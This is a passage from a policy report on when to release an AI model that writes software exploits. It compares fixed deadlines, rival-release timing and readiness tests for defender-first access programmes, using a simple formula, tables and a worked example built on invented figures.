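A fixed deadline is the simplest rule. Software makers know that Google Project Zero will normally publish after 90 days, so they can plan for it and can't expect to persuade Project Zero to wait longer. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Anthropic plans to cut its own deadline to 30 days for serious flaws.

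Deadlines work less well for releasing models than for fixing software flaws. If Microsoft misses a deadline to fix a flaw, the embarrassing publicity puts pressure on it to finish. But if the members of a defender-first programme are slow and the developer releases the model anyway, much of the harm falls on people who were never in the programme. With a deadline, those people at least know when to be ready, which they wouldn't with an open-ended wait.

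A developer could instead wait until a rival is about to release an equivalent model. This avoids holding a model back after attackers have an equivalent, but it requires a good forecast. A six-month deadline, the early end of Logan Graham's guess in April, would have fallen on 7 October, 40 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The four-month lag at the low end of AISI's estimate would have given 7 August, three weeks before the release, but AISI published that estimate only in July. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice, too little for a defender who has not yet started preparing.

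The third option is a test of readiness, such as releasing the model once 90% of the systems at risk have installed the critical fixes. This measures what the wait is meant to achieve. But when Verizon studied flaws that attackers were using, about 8% were still unfixed after a year, so a 95% threshold would have delayed release by more than a year. Members who profit from exclusive access also have a reason to report that they are not ready, so someone else would have to count the installations, which are hard to see from outside. Remote scans can identify the software on many servers connected to the internet, but not on equipment they can't reach, such as an imaging machine in a hospital.

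A readiness test also has a less obvious fault, which Commey's model helps to explain. Let d be the rate per year at which selected defenders finish deploying a defence, and r the rate at which skilled attackers get a substitute. If the developer waits T years before a general release, the chance that a defender finishes before the attackers have the capability is

d/(d + r) × (1 − e^(−(d + r)T))

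Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it endless would barely raise that. In Commey's baseline, defenders need 146 days on average and skilled attackers need 384. A two-week window like Z.ai's then succeeds 9% of the time, and a 143-day window succeeds 54% of the time.

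To find the best wait, suppose that a deployment finished in time is worth B and that each year of waiting costs C. Another day is worth its cost only while enough defenders are still likely to finish ahead of the attackers, and the best length is

T = ln(Bd/C)/(d + r)

or zero if that is negative. The table assumes that a year of waiting costs half as much as a successful deployment is worth. All the figures are invented.

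| Average time defenders need | Average time until attackers have a substitute | Best wait | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 year | 151 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 120 days | 108 days | 50% |
| 15 months | 1 year | 95 days | 17% |
| 2 years | 1 year | None | – |

The best wait is shorter when rivals are faster, but also when defenders are very slow, because most of them won't finish in time however long the developer waits. A readiness test on its own would instead make the developer wait longest for the slowest defenders. Those defenders would gain more from a defence that is quicker to install, such as isolating old equipment.

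The most sensible rule therefore combines the three. The developer announces a latest release date at the start, and releases the model earlier if most of the important fixes are in place or attackers have an equivalent. An independent body should decide whether either condition has been met, since the developer and its partners have a commercial interest in the decision.

### 63, 143 and 168 days

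Three figures in this report look as though they measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | Average time to remedy a flaw | Data from the software sector |
| 143 days | Time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights | Two dates in 2026 |
| 168 days | Best defender-first window in a game with two flaws | A calculation from estimated success rates and an assumed cost of delay |

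We can't conclude that defenders in 2026 had more than twice the time they needed, or that they had 25 days less than they should have had.

The 63 days are counted separately for each flaw, starting when a partner learns of it. A partner that learned of a flaw on day 10 and took 63 days to remedy it would have finished on day 73, well before GLM-5.3 came out on day 143. If the partner learned of the flaw on day 100, it would have finished on day 163, 20 days too late. If partners found flaws at a steady pace from day 0 and took exactly 63 days to remedy each one, they would have remedied about 56% of the flaws found by day 143. The share would be much lower for flaws that waited months for a volunteer to read the report.

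In the game by Landolt and colleagues, the best window is 168 days with two flaws and 84 days with one. The 143 days in 2026 fall short of the first window but are more than enough for the second. The game's installation rate also comes from the 63 days, so the 168-day and 63-day figures are not independent. For both reasons, 168 days should not be read as a target that 2026 narrowly missed.

The 143-day wait ended when Z.ai was ready to publish, regardless of what defenders had finished by then, so nobody chose its length either. Judging whether it was long enough requires knowing what share of the dangerous flaws had fixes installed on most systems by 28 August, and none of the three figures measures that.

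### A worked checklist

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory has finished a closed model that writes exploits far better than any public one. The laboratory estimates that an open-weight equivalent is equally likely to arrive on any day between day 60 and day 240. Sixty software makers, whose products run on 60% of the systems at risk, could find and fix the most important flaws and install the repairs in 90 days. Attackers are mainly stockpiling exploits. The laboratory estimates a 10% chance of a serious leak from these makers.

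| Condition | This model | Favours general release | Favours defender-first release | Favours an embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are kept out | Equivalent due between day 60 and day 240 | Attackers have an equivalent or soon will | Equivalent due after defenders can finish | No equivalent is near, but any sharing would probably leak |
| Defenders can coordinate cheaply | 60 makers cover 60% of systems | Most defenders who need the model are too numerous to vet | A group small enough to vet covers most systems | Defenders can act on a warning, without the model |
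| Attackers don't prepare equally well | They are saving exploits | They gain more from the wait than defenders do | Fixes will ruin what they have saved | What they have saved loses its value with time |
| A defence can be deployed | In 90 days | It is already in place, or can't be in time | The model helps to build it, and it can be installed in time | It doesn't exist yet, and research on it doesn't need the model |

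All four answers support releasing the model to defenders first. There is an 83% chance that an equivalent model arrives after day 90, and the 10% risk of a leak lowers the chance of success to 75%. Since the sixty makers cover 60% of systems, the laboratory can expect about 45% of all systems to have the repairs in time.

The laboratory can then check whether a wider circle would do better. Suppose that 500 organisations would cover 85% of systems but have a 30% chance of a serious leak. The expected share would rise to about 50%, so the wider circle would be slightly better. If the chance of a leak were 40%, the share would fall to 42.5% and the laboratory should keep to the sixty makers. The calculation assumes that any serious leak ruins the whole effort, which is too pessimistic if the laboratory can cut off a stolen account. It also leaves out smaller benefits, such as repairs that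 arrive late but still stop later attacks.

The laboratory could announce that the wait will end by day 150. It should release the model sooner if the fixes reach most of the covered systems or an equivalent model appears. After the release, it can still restrict the exploit-writing functions to vetted users, as OpenAI does, if the equivalent model is not yet as good at writing exploits.

Suppose that on day 5 a rival announces that it will release an equivalent model with open weights on day 19. The sixty makers can't finish by then, and everyone outside the circle would face well-equipped attackers without having had the model themselves. The laboratory should prepare a general release with safeguards for about the same date, and use the two weeks to have the makers repair the flaws that are quickest to fix.

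An embargo would make more sense if the model had instead found a practical way to break a widely used encryption standard. Users would need to know which standard to replace and how urgently, but they wouldn't need the method. Sharing it with 500 organisations would add 500 possible leaks without helping anyone replace the standard faster. The laboratory should show the method to a few cryptographers who can confirm it, warn everyone else, and keep the details secret while users switch. Each year the method stayed secret, more of the information in already recorded messages would also go out of date.
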